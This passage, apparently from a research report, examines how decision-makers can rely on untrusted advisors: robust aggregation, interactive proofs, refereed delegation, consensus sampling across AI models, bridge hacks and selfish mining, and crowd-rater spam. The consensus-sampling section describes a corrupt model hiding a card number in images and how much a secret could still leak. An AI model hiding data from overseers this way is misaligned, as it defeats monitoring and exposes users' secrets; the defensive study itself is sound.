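As a remedy, they allow ties between options that the advisors find hard to separate. In another example, 52% prefer B to C, 51% prefer C to D and 70% prefer B to D. The method can tie B with C, or C with D, but a tie among all three would hide the clear preference for B over D. In small tests with four options, allowing ties often made the result much harder to change and barely reduced its agreement with the advisors. Tying every option together would make the ranking impossible to attack, but the decision-maker would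 learn nothing from it.

### Bounded scales and shared errors

Scores on a fixed scale raise the same difficulty as rankings. A mean of percentages always stays between 0 and 100, so by the formal definition it has the highest possible breakdown point, even though four corrupt advisors moved it from 14 to 53.3. A rule that always returns 14, whatever the advisors report, has the same breakdown point. Hampel, in a comment on Davies and Gather's paper, argues that the breakdown point should be "a flexible tool" that statisticians adapt to each problem.

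On a bounded scale, the decision-maker can instead choose an error large enough to matter and count the corrupt advisors needed to cause it. With the nine estimates above, moving the result by ten points takes one corrupt advisor for the mean, three for the trimmed mean and five for the median. Moving it by two points takes one for the mean and two for either the trimmed mean or the median, so the median is no safer than the trimmed mean against errors that small.

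Breakdown points also don't cover common-cause failures, because an error that all the honest advisors share shifts the median just as it shifts the mean. This is a practical concern for AI judges, since Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between the failures of judges on their panels.

Robust rules can make a shared error harder to correct. Suppose eight advisors overlook a security hole and put the risk at 14%, while the ninth finds it and reports 90%. The mean rises to 22.4%, but the median and trimmed mean stay at 14%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* observes that a robust rule has to discard the reports that look most informative, because those are the ones an attacker would forge.

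## How checking, trusted samples and abstention reduce the number of honest advisors needed

The limits of one half and one third apply to a decision-maker who has only the advisors' reports. One who can check even a small part of the advice, or who may decline to answer, can manage with fewer honest advisors. Suppose eight advisors overlook a security hole and only the ninth finds it. The median of their risk estimates doesn't reflect the ninth's finding. But the ninth might also supply an input that makes the program print its users' passwords, and the decision-maker can confirm this by running the program on that input, regardless of how many advisors are honest.

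### Advice that proves itself

The password-printing input is a certificate, which is evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check. Many questions have certificates for only one of the two answers. An advisor can prove that a program has a security hole with one bad input, but to prove that it has none, the advisor would need something like a formal proof covering every possible input, which a computer can check line by line.

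An interactive proof replaces written evidence with questions that a liar could answer only by luck. Suppose a colour-blind buyer has two balls that look identical to him, and a seller claims that one is red and the other green. The buyer puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A seller who is telling the truth can always answer correctly, but one who is lying has to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. The buyer doesn't need to see the colours or trust the seller, as long as the seller can't see the coin.

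Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1985). Shamir proved in *IP = PSPACE* (1992) that a single untrusted advisor with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any PSPACE question, the same class that debate reaches with two advisors. Protection against wrong answers therefore requires no honest advisors (0-of-N), although an advisor can still prevent the judge from reaching an answer by refusing to respond. A second advisor is useful mainly because it makes checking more efficient. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman report in *Refereed Learning* (2025) that protocols that assume one honest advisor out of two are simpler and much more efficient than those designed for a single untrusted one.

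### One honest server and one checked step

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) consider a client who pays several servers to run a long calculation. The method, called refereed delegation, gives the client the right result as long as one server is honest.

1. Each server runs the whole calculation and reports the result. If all the results match, the client accepts.
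2. If two servers disagree, the client asks both for a hash of their memory halfway through the calculation. A hash is a short fingerprint of a large amount of data.
3. If the fingerprints match, the disagreement arose in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The client asks about the middle of that half, and so on.
4. When a single step remains, the client carries it out and rejects any server that got it wrong.

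Suppose a calculation has 16 steps. The servers agree after step 8, disagree after steps 12 and 10, and agree after step 9, so the client only has to carry out step 10. This takes four questions, and a calculation of a billion steps takes about 30. The servers can also arrange their fingerprints in a tree to prove the contents of the few memory cells the disputed step uses without sending the rest. According to *Outsourcing Computation* (2019), the client's work then grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the memory.

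With nine servers, the client needs to settle at most eight disputes. An honest server never loses a dispute, even if the other eight collude. It can always find its opponent's error because it has run the calculation and knows what the memory should contain after every step. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has no such record to check against.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for Windows programs and found it practical on commercial cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also presents a one-round protocol for calculations that many processors can share efficiently. This protocol is secure even against servers with unlimited computing power.

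Refereed delegation requires a fully specified calculation whose input the client can read, which rules out questions such as "Is this program safe?" Canetti, Linder and Wagaman extend the approach to asking which of two AI models is more accurate, a question somewhat closer to judgement. In their example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. The researcher draws a random sample of proteins and asks two advisors for the models' predictions and the true results. If the advisors disagree on any value, the researcher checks one disputed value, with at most one experiment, and accepts all the other values from the advisor who was right. This relies on their assumption that an honest advisor reports every value correctly.

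A random sample is not enough if the two models differ on only a few proteins out of billions. For this case, the paper presents a protocol in which the advisors help the researcher sample at random from only the inputs on which the models differ. The researcher then picks the model with fewer errors on that sample. The advisors show that they have not rigged the sample by reporting totals over all inputs, such as the number on which the models differ. The researcher traces any false total to a single input by repeatedly halving the range. The researcher still needs only one experiment, whereas with a single untrusted advisor, comparable accuracy would require the true result for almost every input. But the advisors may have to examine every input, and Canetti, Linder and Wagaman show that no general protocol can avoid this exponential work.

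### Somebody has to keep checking

Optimistic rollups apply the same idea to payments. A rollup such as Arbitrum processes transactions outside Ethereum and posts the results to Ethereum. Ethereum does not recompute the results but accepts them after a waiting period, usually a week, unless someone objects. An objector produces a fraud proof by narrowing the dispute with the other side to a small step that Ethereum can check. Anyone may object, so Arbitrum's developers need to assume only that some honest party is willing to take part. By "honest" they mean honest, competent and diligent.

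Watchers have little incentive to keep checking when fraud is rare. Suppose a watcher spends $10 to recompute a batch of transactions and earns $10,000 for exposing a fraud. Checking then pays only if more than one batch in 1,000 is fraudulent. If the watchers deter all fraud, they earn nothing and some of them quit, which makes fraud attractive again. Engineers call this the verifier's dilemma. Adding watchers only partly helps, because each may rely on the others. If nine watchers each check a random tenth of the batches, about 39% of batches go unchecked.

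One remedy is to plant false results and pay watchers who find them. With one planted error in every 500 batches, a lone watcher would earn $20 per batch on average, twice the cost of checking. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman argue that, in their own setting, large enough rewards and harsh enough penalties would make truthful reporting pay even if neither advisor is honest by nature. They also report that one refereed delegation protocol is in commercial use among competing providers who have financial reasons to tell the truth.

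### Advisors with opposed interests

Economists have studied when selfish advisors reveal the truth without such fines. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) consider advisors who care only about the decision and can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose a vendor has ten test reports on a program and shows a buyer only eight, all good. A buyer who knows there are ten should assume the other two are bad. A vendor with nine good reports therefore gains by showing all nine, and withholding a report never helps. The buyer needs only one advisor here, even a selfish one, but has to know what the vendor wants and what evidence it could have shown.

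Competition between advisors allows the buyer to be less sophisticated. Suppose the full evidence would justify a price of $50,000, and a second advisor, who knows everything the vendor knows, wants the lowest possible price. If the buyer is about to pay $60,000, the second advisor can produce the missing bad reports, and if the buyer is about to pay $40,000, the vendor can produce the missing good ones. Milgrom and Roberts show that even a naive decision-maker reaches the fully informed decision if, for every other decision, some advisor prefers the fully informed one and can prove the relevant facts.

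Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, show that advisors who are known to have conflicting interests need to be able to prove very little. Suppose the vendor speaks first and claims the program is worth $70,000. The second advisor can prove this figure wrong but can't prove the right one. If the buyer adopts the second advisor's figure whenever the vendor's is refuted, the vendor may end up with $10,000. The vendor does better to claim $50,000, which nobody can refute.

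Neither advisor is honest in the sense of reporting its beliefs regardless of the consequences. The argument now relies on an assumption about their motives instead of their honesty, and that assumption can also fail. For example, if the vendor secretly pays the second advisor, nobody refutes the claim of $70,000.

### Checking only disputed answers

Some decision-makers can find the right answer to any question, but only with a lot of work. They can avoid most of that work by checking only the questions on which advisors disagree.

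Suppose two of nine advisors are perfect and seven are corrupt. If at least eight give the same answer, one of the perfect advisors is among them, so the answer is right. Otherwise at least two advisors are wrong, so the decision-maker finds the right answer independently and removes everyone who got it wrong. The same reasoning applies to the remaining advisors, so after three checks at most three are left. Two of those are perfect, so the majority is right from then on.

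With this procedure, unlike the halving algorithm, the decision-maker never acts on a wrong answer. It works even against the eight liars who saved their lies for the power station, because the one perfect advisor disagrees with them and the decision-maker checks before acting. But the decision-maker must be able to check any question on which the advisors might disagree, including the most important ones.

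Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, use a similar method to train a classifier on labels from crowd workers. Even if 80% of the workers are adversarial, the number of trusted answers the method needs does not grow with the amount of data. The honest workers may make mistakes, but their error rate must be below one-sixteenth of the fraction of workers who are honest, or below 1.25% if 20% are honest.

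### A short list and a small trusted sample

When half the advisors are corrupt, the honest and corrupt advisors can look alike. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) ask whether this symmetry is the only obstacle. If a quarter of a large data set is honest, the set can contain at most four separate groups of that size, each supporting a different answer. An algorithm can't tell which group is honest, but it may be able to return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. This approach works because corrupt data that resemble the honest data do little harm, and an algorithm can put data that look very different into a separate group.

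In semi-verified learning, the decision-maker also has a small set of data known to be genuine and uses it to choose from the list. The number of verified points needed to choose among m candidates is roughly proportional to log m, so choosing from 16 answers takes only about twice as many points as choosing from four.

The result is less accurate when less of the data is honest. In one of Charikar and colleagues' main results, the possible error in estimating an average grows roughly as 1/√α, where α is the honest share, so it is about five times as large with 1% honest data as with 25%.

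A longer list can be more accurate. In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) prove that halving the permitted error raises the necessary length of the list to roughly its fourth power when the honest data are normally distributed. Their method then also needs about 16 times as many trusted points, but that number does not depend on how many quantities the decision-maker is estimating.

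### One manager and a crowd of raters

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applies this approach to a manager who wants to select the best items from a large collection, such as translations written by crowd workers. A share α of the raters is reliable. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

1. The manager gives each rater a random selection of items.
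2. An algorithm estimates each rater's list of the best items, including items that this rater never saw. It looks for lists that fit the ratings and also follow a small number of common patterns. Reliable raters roughly agree on the order of the items, so their lists should be nearly the same.
3. After all the raters have finished, the manager rates a small random sample. The timing prevents the corrupt raters from adapting to the manager's ratings.
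4. The algorithm finds the lists that best match the manager's ratings, averages them and turns the average into a final selection.

The manager's own ratings are essential if α is below one half, because corrupt raters could otherwise form a group that looks just like the reliable raters.

Let β be the share of items the manager wants to keep, and ε the permitted loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If each rater supplies on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings and the manager supplies on the order of 1/(βε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, then with at least 99% probability the selection's average quality is at most ε below that of the true best items. The table gives these expressions for β = 0.1 without constants or logarithmic factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

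| Reliable share (α) | Permitted loss (ε) | Ratings per rater | Ratings by the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 6.4 million | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.05 | 12.8 million | 4,000 |

No real rater could do this much work. Steinhardt and colleagues think each rater could probably give fewer ratings, while the manager already gives close to the minimum.

The manager's work does not grow with the pool, because the number of groups to tell apart depends only on α, the fraction of raters who are reliable. If a quarter are reliable, there are at most four separate groups of that size, whether the pool has a hundred raters or a million. The manager only has to find out which group agrees with the manager. As in an opinion poll, the sample size needed depends on the precision required, not on the size of the population. The work per rater also stays constant as long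 as the number of items grows no faster than the number of raters.

Reliable raters may be harsh or lenient, as long as they tend to rank the items as the manager would. They may also make mistakes, though this weakens the guarantee. If each yes-or-no rating matches the manager's opinion with probability 60%, the bound on the loss becomes 6ε. The theorem requires their errors to be independent, so it does not cover a misconception they all share.

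*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows how small the reliable share of raters can be in principle. Suppose each rater answers yes or no about ten items, which allows 1,024 possible patterns of answers. If more than one rater in 1,024 is reliable and never wrong, the true pattern appears more often than average, so the decision-maker can rule out every pattern that doesn't. At least one such pattern always exists. The decision-maker can then recover almost all the true values by combining a fixed number of trusted answers with the exclusions from every possible set of ten items.

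The required share rises to about 16% if reliable raters are right only 60% of the time. The method would also need more than 10²⁰ raters for 100 items and ten ratings each.

### Permission to give no answer

Trusted samples don't help if nobody can recognise a bad answer. For example, an AI model might hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a security hole in a long program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that compares the probabilities several models assign to each answer, without inspecting the answers themselves, and that can abstain.

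The method takes k models, an assumed number s of safe ones and a maximum number of rounds R. In each round, it picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It then calculates the answer's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k. If it accepts no answer in R rounds, it abstains.

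Suppose there are three models and s is 2. Each model can give one of two harmless answers, A or B, or an unsafe answer, X. Models 1 and 2 are safe and rarely produce X, while model 3 is corrupt and always does.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Chance of being drawn | Chance of acceptance if drawn | Chance of being returned in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 33.3% | 60% | 20% |
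| B | 39% | 59% | 0% | 32.7% | 59.7% | 19.5% |
| X | 1% | 1% | 100% | 34% | 2.9% | 1% |

Sampling from a randomly chosen model would produce X 34% of the time. One round of consensus sampling returns X only 1% of the time, because models 1 and 2 both give it low probability, but the round yields no answer 59.5% of the time. Allowing up to five rounds lowers the abstention rate to 7.5% and raises the chance of returning X to 2.3%.

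In general, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, which is 5% in this example. The bound holds for any set of answers that someone might later judge unsafe, and nobody has to know which models are safe.

For the method to answer often, the safe models must overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same answers. The overlap is the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities for each answer, summed over all answers, which in the example is 40% + 39% + 1% = 80%. If it were only 20%, the method would be guaranteed to abstain with probability at most 0.9^R, which is 59% for five rounds and doesn't fall below 10% until 22 rounds. Overlap is plausible for yes-or-no questions or chemical formulas, but it can be tiny for long texts, because two safe models may word the same advice in completely different ways.

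If only one model is safe, s must be 1, so the method uses only the smallest probability for each answer. A corrupt model can make it abstain by giving zero probability to everything the safe model might produce. In the example, setting s to 1 would make A and B impossible, because model 3 never gives those answers. The method would abstain in 99% of single rounds and return X in the other 1%. The risk bound would still hold, but every answer it returned would be unsafe. One safe model is therefore enough to limit the risk, but the guarantee against frequent abstention requires a safe majority as well as overlap.

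In a small experiment, Kalai and colleagues used two ordinary sources of images and a third that hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when allowed one round and on none when allowed four. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The corrupt source was also easy to guard against, because it gave its own picture a probability of one.

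The guarantee applies to each answer separately. With R rounds, an answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, or about 2.3 bits for four rounds. The card number had 67 bits, so the bound alone would not rule out leaking it over about 29 answers. Consensus sampling also protects poorly against failures with a common cause. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against a back door planted in one model than against a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

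A follow-up from December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, removes abstention. When all R rounds fail, its method returns one of the rejected answers. The paper reports that this raises the "safe rate" from 20% to 83% in tests with a safe majority. The safe rate is the share of all runs that end with an answer from a safe model, so the original method's abstentions lower its rate as much as answers from unsafe models do.

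| Result with a safe majority | Original method | Version without abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| No answer | 71.8% | 0% |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |

The new version therefore returns answers from unsafe models more than twice as often, although such answers make up a smaller share of those it gives. When the unsafe models colluded, it returned their answers 32% of the time, against about 16% for the original. The paper's risk bound has an extra term for the case in which all rounds fail, which the proof treats as negligible. But the original method abstains in that case, and it did so 72% of the time in these tests. The original is the better choice for a decision-maker who can tolerate no answer better than an unsafe one.

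| What the decision-maker can use | Honest advisors needed | Cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| A complete proof | None | An advisor must be able and willing to produce it |
| A check of one step in a calculation | One | The calculation must be fully specified, and someone honest must keep checking |
| Opposed interests and evidence that nobody can forge | None | The advisors must know the facts and must not collude |
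| The right answer to any disputed question | One, who must be perfect | Up to N − 1 checks, possibly on the most important questions |
| A small trusted sample | A minority | Very many ratings, and independent errors among the reliable raters |
| Permission to abstain | One safe model to limit risk, a safe majority to limit abstention | Access to the models' probabilities, and overlap among the safe models |

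## How honest-majority assumptions failed in blockchains, bridges and secure computation

Blockchains test honesty assumptions in practice, because breaking an assumption often lets an attacker steal money. Several of the largest thefts have hit bridges, which lock up coins on one blockchain and issue matching tokens on another. A bridge must verify that each claimed deposit or withdrawal happened, and many bridges rely on a fixed group of key-holders to confirm it. If five of nine keys can release the money, users are assuming that at most four key-holders are corrupt.

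### Ronin: five keys and one break-in

Sky Mavis, the company behind the online game Axie Infinity, built the Ronin blockchain for the game's players and a bridge connecting it to Ethereum. On 23 March 2022, an attacker used five of the bridge's nine keys to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar. The withdrawals were worth more than $500 million in total.

Sky Mavis held four of the nine keys, according to its post-mortem, *Back to Building*. The attacker deceived one employee, got into the company's systems and took control of all four. The fifth key belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, the Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf after the company asked for help with a flood of transactions. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the attacker could use the fifth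 key too. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and took six days to notice the theft.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any one organisation. If nine separate organisations each held one key, the attacker would have about a 0.09% chance of getting at least five keys. Because one break-in at Sky Mavis was enough, the chance was at least 10%, more than 100 times as high. Revoking the permission would have reduced it only to about 4%, since an attacker inside Sky Mavis would then have needed just one of the other five keys.

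Sky Mavis responded by raising the number of key-holders to 11, and aimed to reach 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. New keys make the bridge safer only if other organisations hold them and nobody at Sky Mavis can sign for those organisations.

### Multichain: a divided key under one account

Multichain, which also ran bridges, used secure computation to divide its signing keys among many computers, so that no single computer held a whole key. In July 2023, more than $125 million left its bridges without explanation. A week later, the company announced that Chinese police had detained its chief executive in May. It reported that the computers ran under his personal cloud account and that the other operators had lost access to them.

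If this is right, the number of computers offered little protection, because whoever controlled the account could collect all the shares of a key. The service could also stall, because the rest of the team could not run it without him. Nobody has publicly established who moved the money.

### Bybit: honest signers and a false screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, required several people to approve transfers from its main ether wallet. In February 2025, attackers tampered with the web interface those people used. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) puts the loss at $1.5 billion and attributes the theft to a North Korean group that later attacked LayerZero.

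The attack didn't require any signer to be corrupt because they all relied on the same interface, and ten more signers using it would have made the same mistake.

LayerZero (2026) describes a signing tool that addresses this weakness. Each signer recomputes the transaction's fingerprint on their own machine and runs a private program that checks for anything suspicious. The signers don't tell the company or one another what their programs check for, so an attacker can't easily design one false transaction that passes every check.

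Separate checks do not stop an attacker who deceives the signers one at a time. According to the security firm Runtime Verification, attackers spent several weeks deceiving signers at Drift Protocol, a trading service, before taking $285 million in April 2026.

### Kelp DAO: one verifier and its sources

LayerZero carries messages between blockchains. Each application that uses it chooses one or more verifiers, which must confirm that an event happened on one blockchain before the other acts on it. Kelp DAO, which issues a token called rsETH, relied on only one verifier, which LayerZero ran. On 18 April 2026, this verifier confirmed a transfer that had never happened, and the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

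This was nominally a 1-of-1 assumption, but LayerZero's one verifier is a committee of servers that each sign a message. The servers read the blockchain through several data nodes, some of which belong to outside providers. According to LayerZero, the attackers tricked a developer into downloading malicious software in March and used that developer's credentials to reach two of the company's own data nodes. They then flooded the outside nodes with traffic, which left the verifier with only the two corrupted ones. The servers signed messages based on data from those two nodes. LayerZero says the attackers did not steal any signing keys.

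The two nodes ran on separate clusters in separate regions. The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) called them "independent". But the attacker reached both nodes through one person's credentials, so the separation did not help.

The corrupted nodes gave false data to the verifier and correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools, which is a Byzantine fault. The attackers only had to make the outside nodes unavailable, not corrupt them. If the verifier had stopped working when it lost its outside sources, Kelp's users would have faced a delay instead of a theft. LayerZero concedes that the design of its signing service "assumed its RPC layer was honest", where the RPC layer means the data nodes.

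### Who chose a single verifier

LayerZero and Kelp agree that the breach began in LayerZero's systems, but they disagree about why Kelp used only one verifier. In April, LayerZero blamed Kelp for using one verifier against its advice. In its 18 May report, LayerZero added that Kelp had previously required two verifiers and then switched to one.

Kelp maintains that a single verifier was the default in LayerZero's documentation and that LayerZero had confirmed it as appropriate (The Block, *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit*). In May, Kelp published a screenshot in which a LayerZero employee apparently wrote that there was "no problem on using defaults". CoinDesk could not authenticate the screenshot (*Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup*, 2026). LayerZero told CoinDesk that nearly all its defaults use several verifiers, and that its single-verifier templates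 point to a dummy that rejects every message until the developer replaces it.

Applications record these settings on the blockchain, so outsiders should be able to check whether Kelp switched from two verifiers to one. It is harder to establish what LayerZero's staff advised. Using one verifier was common. In *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, yyctrader cites data showing that 47% of 2,665 active application contracts used one verifier, 45% used two and about 5% used three or more. OpenZeppelin, a security firm, also reports that some of the default reference materials used a single verifier.

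On 8 May, LayerZero conceded that it was a mistake to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. It no longer does so and now requires agreement among several independent data sources. According to The Block's *KelpDAO sues LayerZero* (2026), the company behind Kelp filed a court claim in British Columbia on 24 September 2026, alleging negligence, negligent misrepresentation and defamation. Bryan Pellegrino, LayerZero's co-founder, calls the claim meritless.

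A second verifier protects an application only if it doesn't fail together with the first. Kelp alleges that LayerZero's verifier and another company's shared many administrators, though CoinDesk had not verified this. According to LayerZero's report, administrators can delay messages and take fees but cannot forge approvals. If both claims are true, the overlap makes stalls more likely but does not by itself allow a theft. It would be more serious if two verifiers read the same corrupted data nodes, because both would approve the same false message.

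### Ethereum Classic: a majority for hire

Bitcoin and similar blockchains depend on honest participants controlling most of the computing power. Participants called miners compete to solve puzzles, and the winner adds the next block of transactions and collects a reward. Miners build on the longest chain, and blocks outside it earn nothing.

An attacker with more than half the mining power can pay someone on the public chain while secretly building a longer chain that omits the payment. After the recipient hands over something in return, the attacker publishes the secret chain, the other miners switch to it, and the payment disappears. This replacement of recent blocks is called a reorganisation.

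Ethereum Classic, a smaller relative of Ethereum, suffered three such attacks in August 2020, each replacing thousands of blocks. The analytics firm Bitquery estimated that the first brought in about $5.6 million. At the time, the same machines could mine both Ethereum Classic and the much larger Ethereum, and attackers could rent them by the hour, so they could gain a majority without corrupting any existing miners. On a chain that anyone can join, an honest majority of current miners does not prevent an attack if outsiders can cheaply add more computing power than all those miners have.

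### How a minority can gain by hiding blocks

An attacker with less than half the computing power can profit from breaking the rules. A group of miners normally earns a share of the block rewards equal to its share of the computing power. In *Majority Is Not Enough* (journal version 2018), Eyal and Sirer showed that the group can sometimes earn more by temporarily hiding the blocks it finds, a strategy called selfish mining.

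1. When the group finds a block, it keeps it secret and starts on the next one. The other miners continue to work on the old chain.
2. If the others find a block while the group is one block ahead, the group publishes its own at once. Two chains of equal length now compete, and the one that grows first wins.
3. If the others find a block while the group is two ahead, the group publishes both of its blocks. Its chain is longer, so the others' block earns nothing.
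4. If the group is further ahead, it publishes one hidden block for each block the others find, until its lead falls to two and step 3 applies.

The group loses some of the races in step 2, but with enough power it wastes more of the others' work than its own. The result also depends on γ, the share of the other miners who build on the group's block during a race. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, restate Eyal and Sirer's formula for the group's share of the rewards:

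R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

The table gives the results for several values of α.

| Share of computing power (α) | Share of rewards if honest | If selfish, γ = 0 | If selfish, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 19.5% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% |
| 35% | 35% | 36.7% | 41.6% |
| 40% | 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% |

Selfish mining is profitable for a group with more than one third of the mining power if no other miners help it in a race, or more than one quarter if half of them do. The gain is delayed because hiding blocks slows the whole chain at first. The group's larger share of the blocks brings in more money only after the software restores the normal pace by making the puzzles easier.

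Honest miners may earn less than their fair share even when they are the majority. Eyal and Sirer argued that other miners would then join a selfish group for its higher rewards until it became a majority. An honest majority is therefore not a stable assumption if its members lose money by being honest.

### Monero and Qubic: a claimed majority

In August 2025, Qubic, a group of miners, announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a blockchain designed for private payments. Monero does not show who found a block, but Lee and Kim recognised Qubic's blocks by a pattern in the data that miners can add to them. They checked the pattern against keys that Qubic published later.

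Qubic mined about 22% of all Monero blocks over the whole study period. In ten intervals that looked like selfish mining, its share ranged from 23% to 34% and averaged 28%. Its share approached or briefly exceeded 50% in a few six-hour windows, but never reached 51% over a full day or week. Monero produces only about 180 blocks in six hours, so a group with 45% of the mining power would find at least half of them by luck in about one such window in ten.

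The attack also seems to have cost Qubic money. With 28% of the power, a group would earn about 28% of the rewards by mining honestly, but Qubic's actual share was about 25%. Other miners rarely built on its blocks during races, so γ was close to zero. Eyal and Sirer's formula then predicts a share of about 25.5%. A more cautious version of the strategy, which Qubic sometimes appeared to follow, would earn about 18%. Lee and Kim are inconsistent about which intervals earned more than honest mining, but any gains were small.

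The rest of the network still suffered, because longer stretches of the chain were replaced and confirmed payments became less certain to stay confirmed. An attacker who wants publicity may accept a loss, so showing that an attack is unprofitable does not rule it out.

Lee and Kim also show that an attacker whose average share is below the break-even point can still profit by hiding blocks only during the hours when its share is high. A weekly average can therefore look safe even though the assumption fails for part of a day.

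### Counting separate failures

The thefts from Ronin, Multichain, Bybit and Kelp DAO each required fewer separate failures than there were keys, computers or signers.

| Case | Protection on paper | What was enough to defeat it | Loss | False part of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | Five of nine keys | A break-in at one company | 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC | Nine keys meant nine separate holders |
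| Multichain | A key divided among many computers | Reportedly, control of one person's account | More than $125 million | Different people controlled the computers |
| Bybit | Several signers | One falsified interface | $1.5 billion | The signers checked independently |
| Kelp DAO | One verifier with several servers and data nodes | One developer's credentials and a flood of traffic | About $292 million | The data nodes were honest and independent |
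| Ethereum Classic | Most computing power is honest | Rented machines | About $5.6 million in the first attack | Outsiders could not bring in a majority |

The smallest number of separate failures that would defeat the threshold is more useful to know than k or N. Finding it requires asking who administers each party's systems, who else can sign for that party, and which software and data it relies on. For Ronin, that number was one, although the threshold was five. A panel of AI models needs the same check, because its members may share training data or a developer.

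Even this number would not have predicted the Ethereum Classic attacks, because the attackers came from outside the group of existing miners. It also doesn't cover selfish mining, which happens when a group decides to stop following the rules and doesn't require a break-in.

### Why no failure rate follows

These cases show how assumptions can fail, but not how often they do, because operators publish post-mortems after losses. If an attacker corrupts one of two verifiers and the other blocks the theft, the public may never hear of it, so thefts stopped by a second verifier are harder to count than thefts that got past a single one.

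The figures for Kelp's setup don't give a rate either. About 1,250 of the contracts that Kelp cites used a single verifier, and LayerZero reports that the attack affected one application. But an application can have several contracts, and the attackers presumably looked for a valuable target. The risks to the other contracts would also have been far from independent, since many may have relied on the same LayerZero verifier.

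The post-mortems also come from companies with reputations and money at stake, and LayerZero's first description of its data nodes overstated their independence. The Monero study is stronger evidence in this respect, because its authors did not have to rely on Qubic's account and counted blocks from both the hours when the attack failed and the hours when it worked. However, they could not recover every discarded block from the weeks before they set up their own node.

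## Measured rates of careless, spamming and malicious human raters

Researchers can estimate a failure rate for human raters by planting test questions among the real ones. Most of the evidence comes from online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people do short tasks for small payments. The evidence covers crowd workers and survey participants, so it may not apply to the contractors who compare responses for AI companies.

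A careless rater means to do the task but misreads or misunderstands it. A spammer wants the payment and makes no real attempt at the task. A malicious rater wants the final result to be wrong, which is the behaviour worst-case theorems cover. Researchers often use "malicious" more loosely. *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues, 2015) applies it to any worker with ulterior motives, including one who just wants quick money.

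### What each check misses

Gadiraju and colleagues surveyed 1,000 workers through CrowdFlower, a platform that passed tasks on to other marketplaces. 432 of them failed at least one of two attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them can answer. Of the 568 who passed both, 233 still gave poor answers elsewhere, such as "one, two, three" when asked for keywords describing a task. About 6% of the 665 workers who failed a check or gave poor answers had failed a check but otherwise given valid answers.

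Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff (2011), in *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, had 33 MTurk workers judge on a five-point scale how relevant documents were to search queries, then compared each vote with the majority's. Workers they classed as proper matched the majority 75% of the time. Random spammers matched it 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five options. A few "semi-random" spammers matched it 52% of the time, possibly because they answered properly when they suspected a gold question, a test question with a known answer.

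If a rater must get at least three of four gold questions right, then at those rates a proper worker fails 26% of the time, a semi-random spammer passes 34% of the time and a random spammer passes 3% of the time. When the task is to pick the better of two responses, as with preference labels, someone who clicks at random passes 31% of the time. Longer tests separate the groups better, but the company pays for every test question and learns nothing new from the answer.

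Response times expose people who answer faster than anyone could read. They miss spammers who wait before clicking, and they can wrongly flag fast readers. Detecting bots from timing is harder still. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) concedes that the response-time patterns its authors had earlier taken as a sign of bots in their data were not enough to show that any were there.

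Asking the same thing twice can catch people who answer without thinking. Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, asked for respondents' year of birth early in a survey and their age near the end. But when raters compare the same two responses twice, one who always prefers the longer response will choose it both times, while a careful rater who finds them equally good may choose differently the second time.

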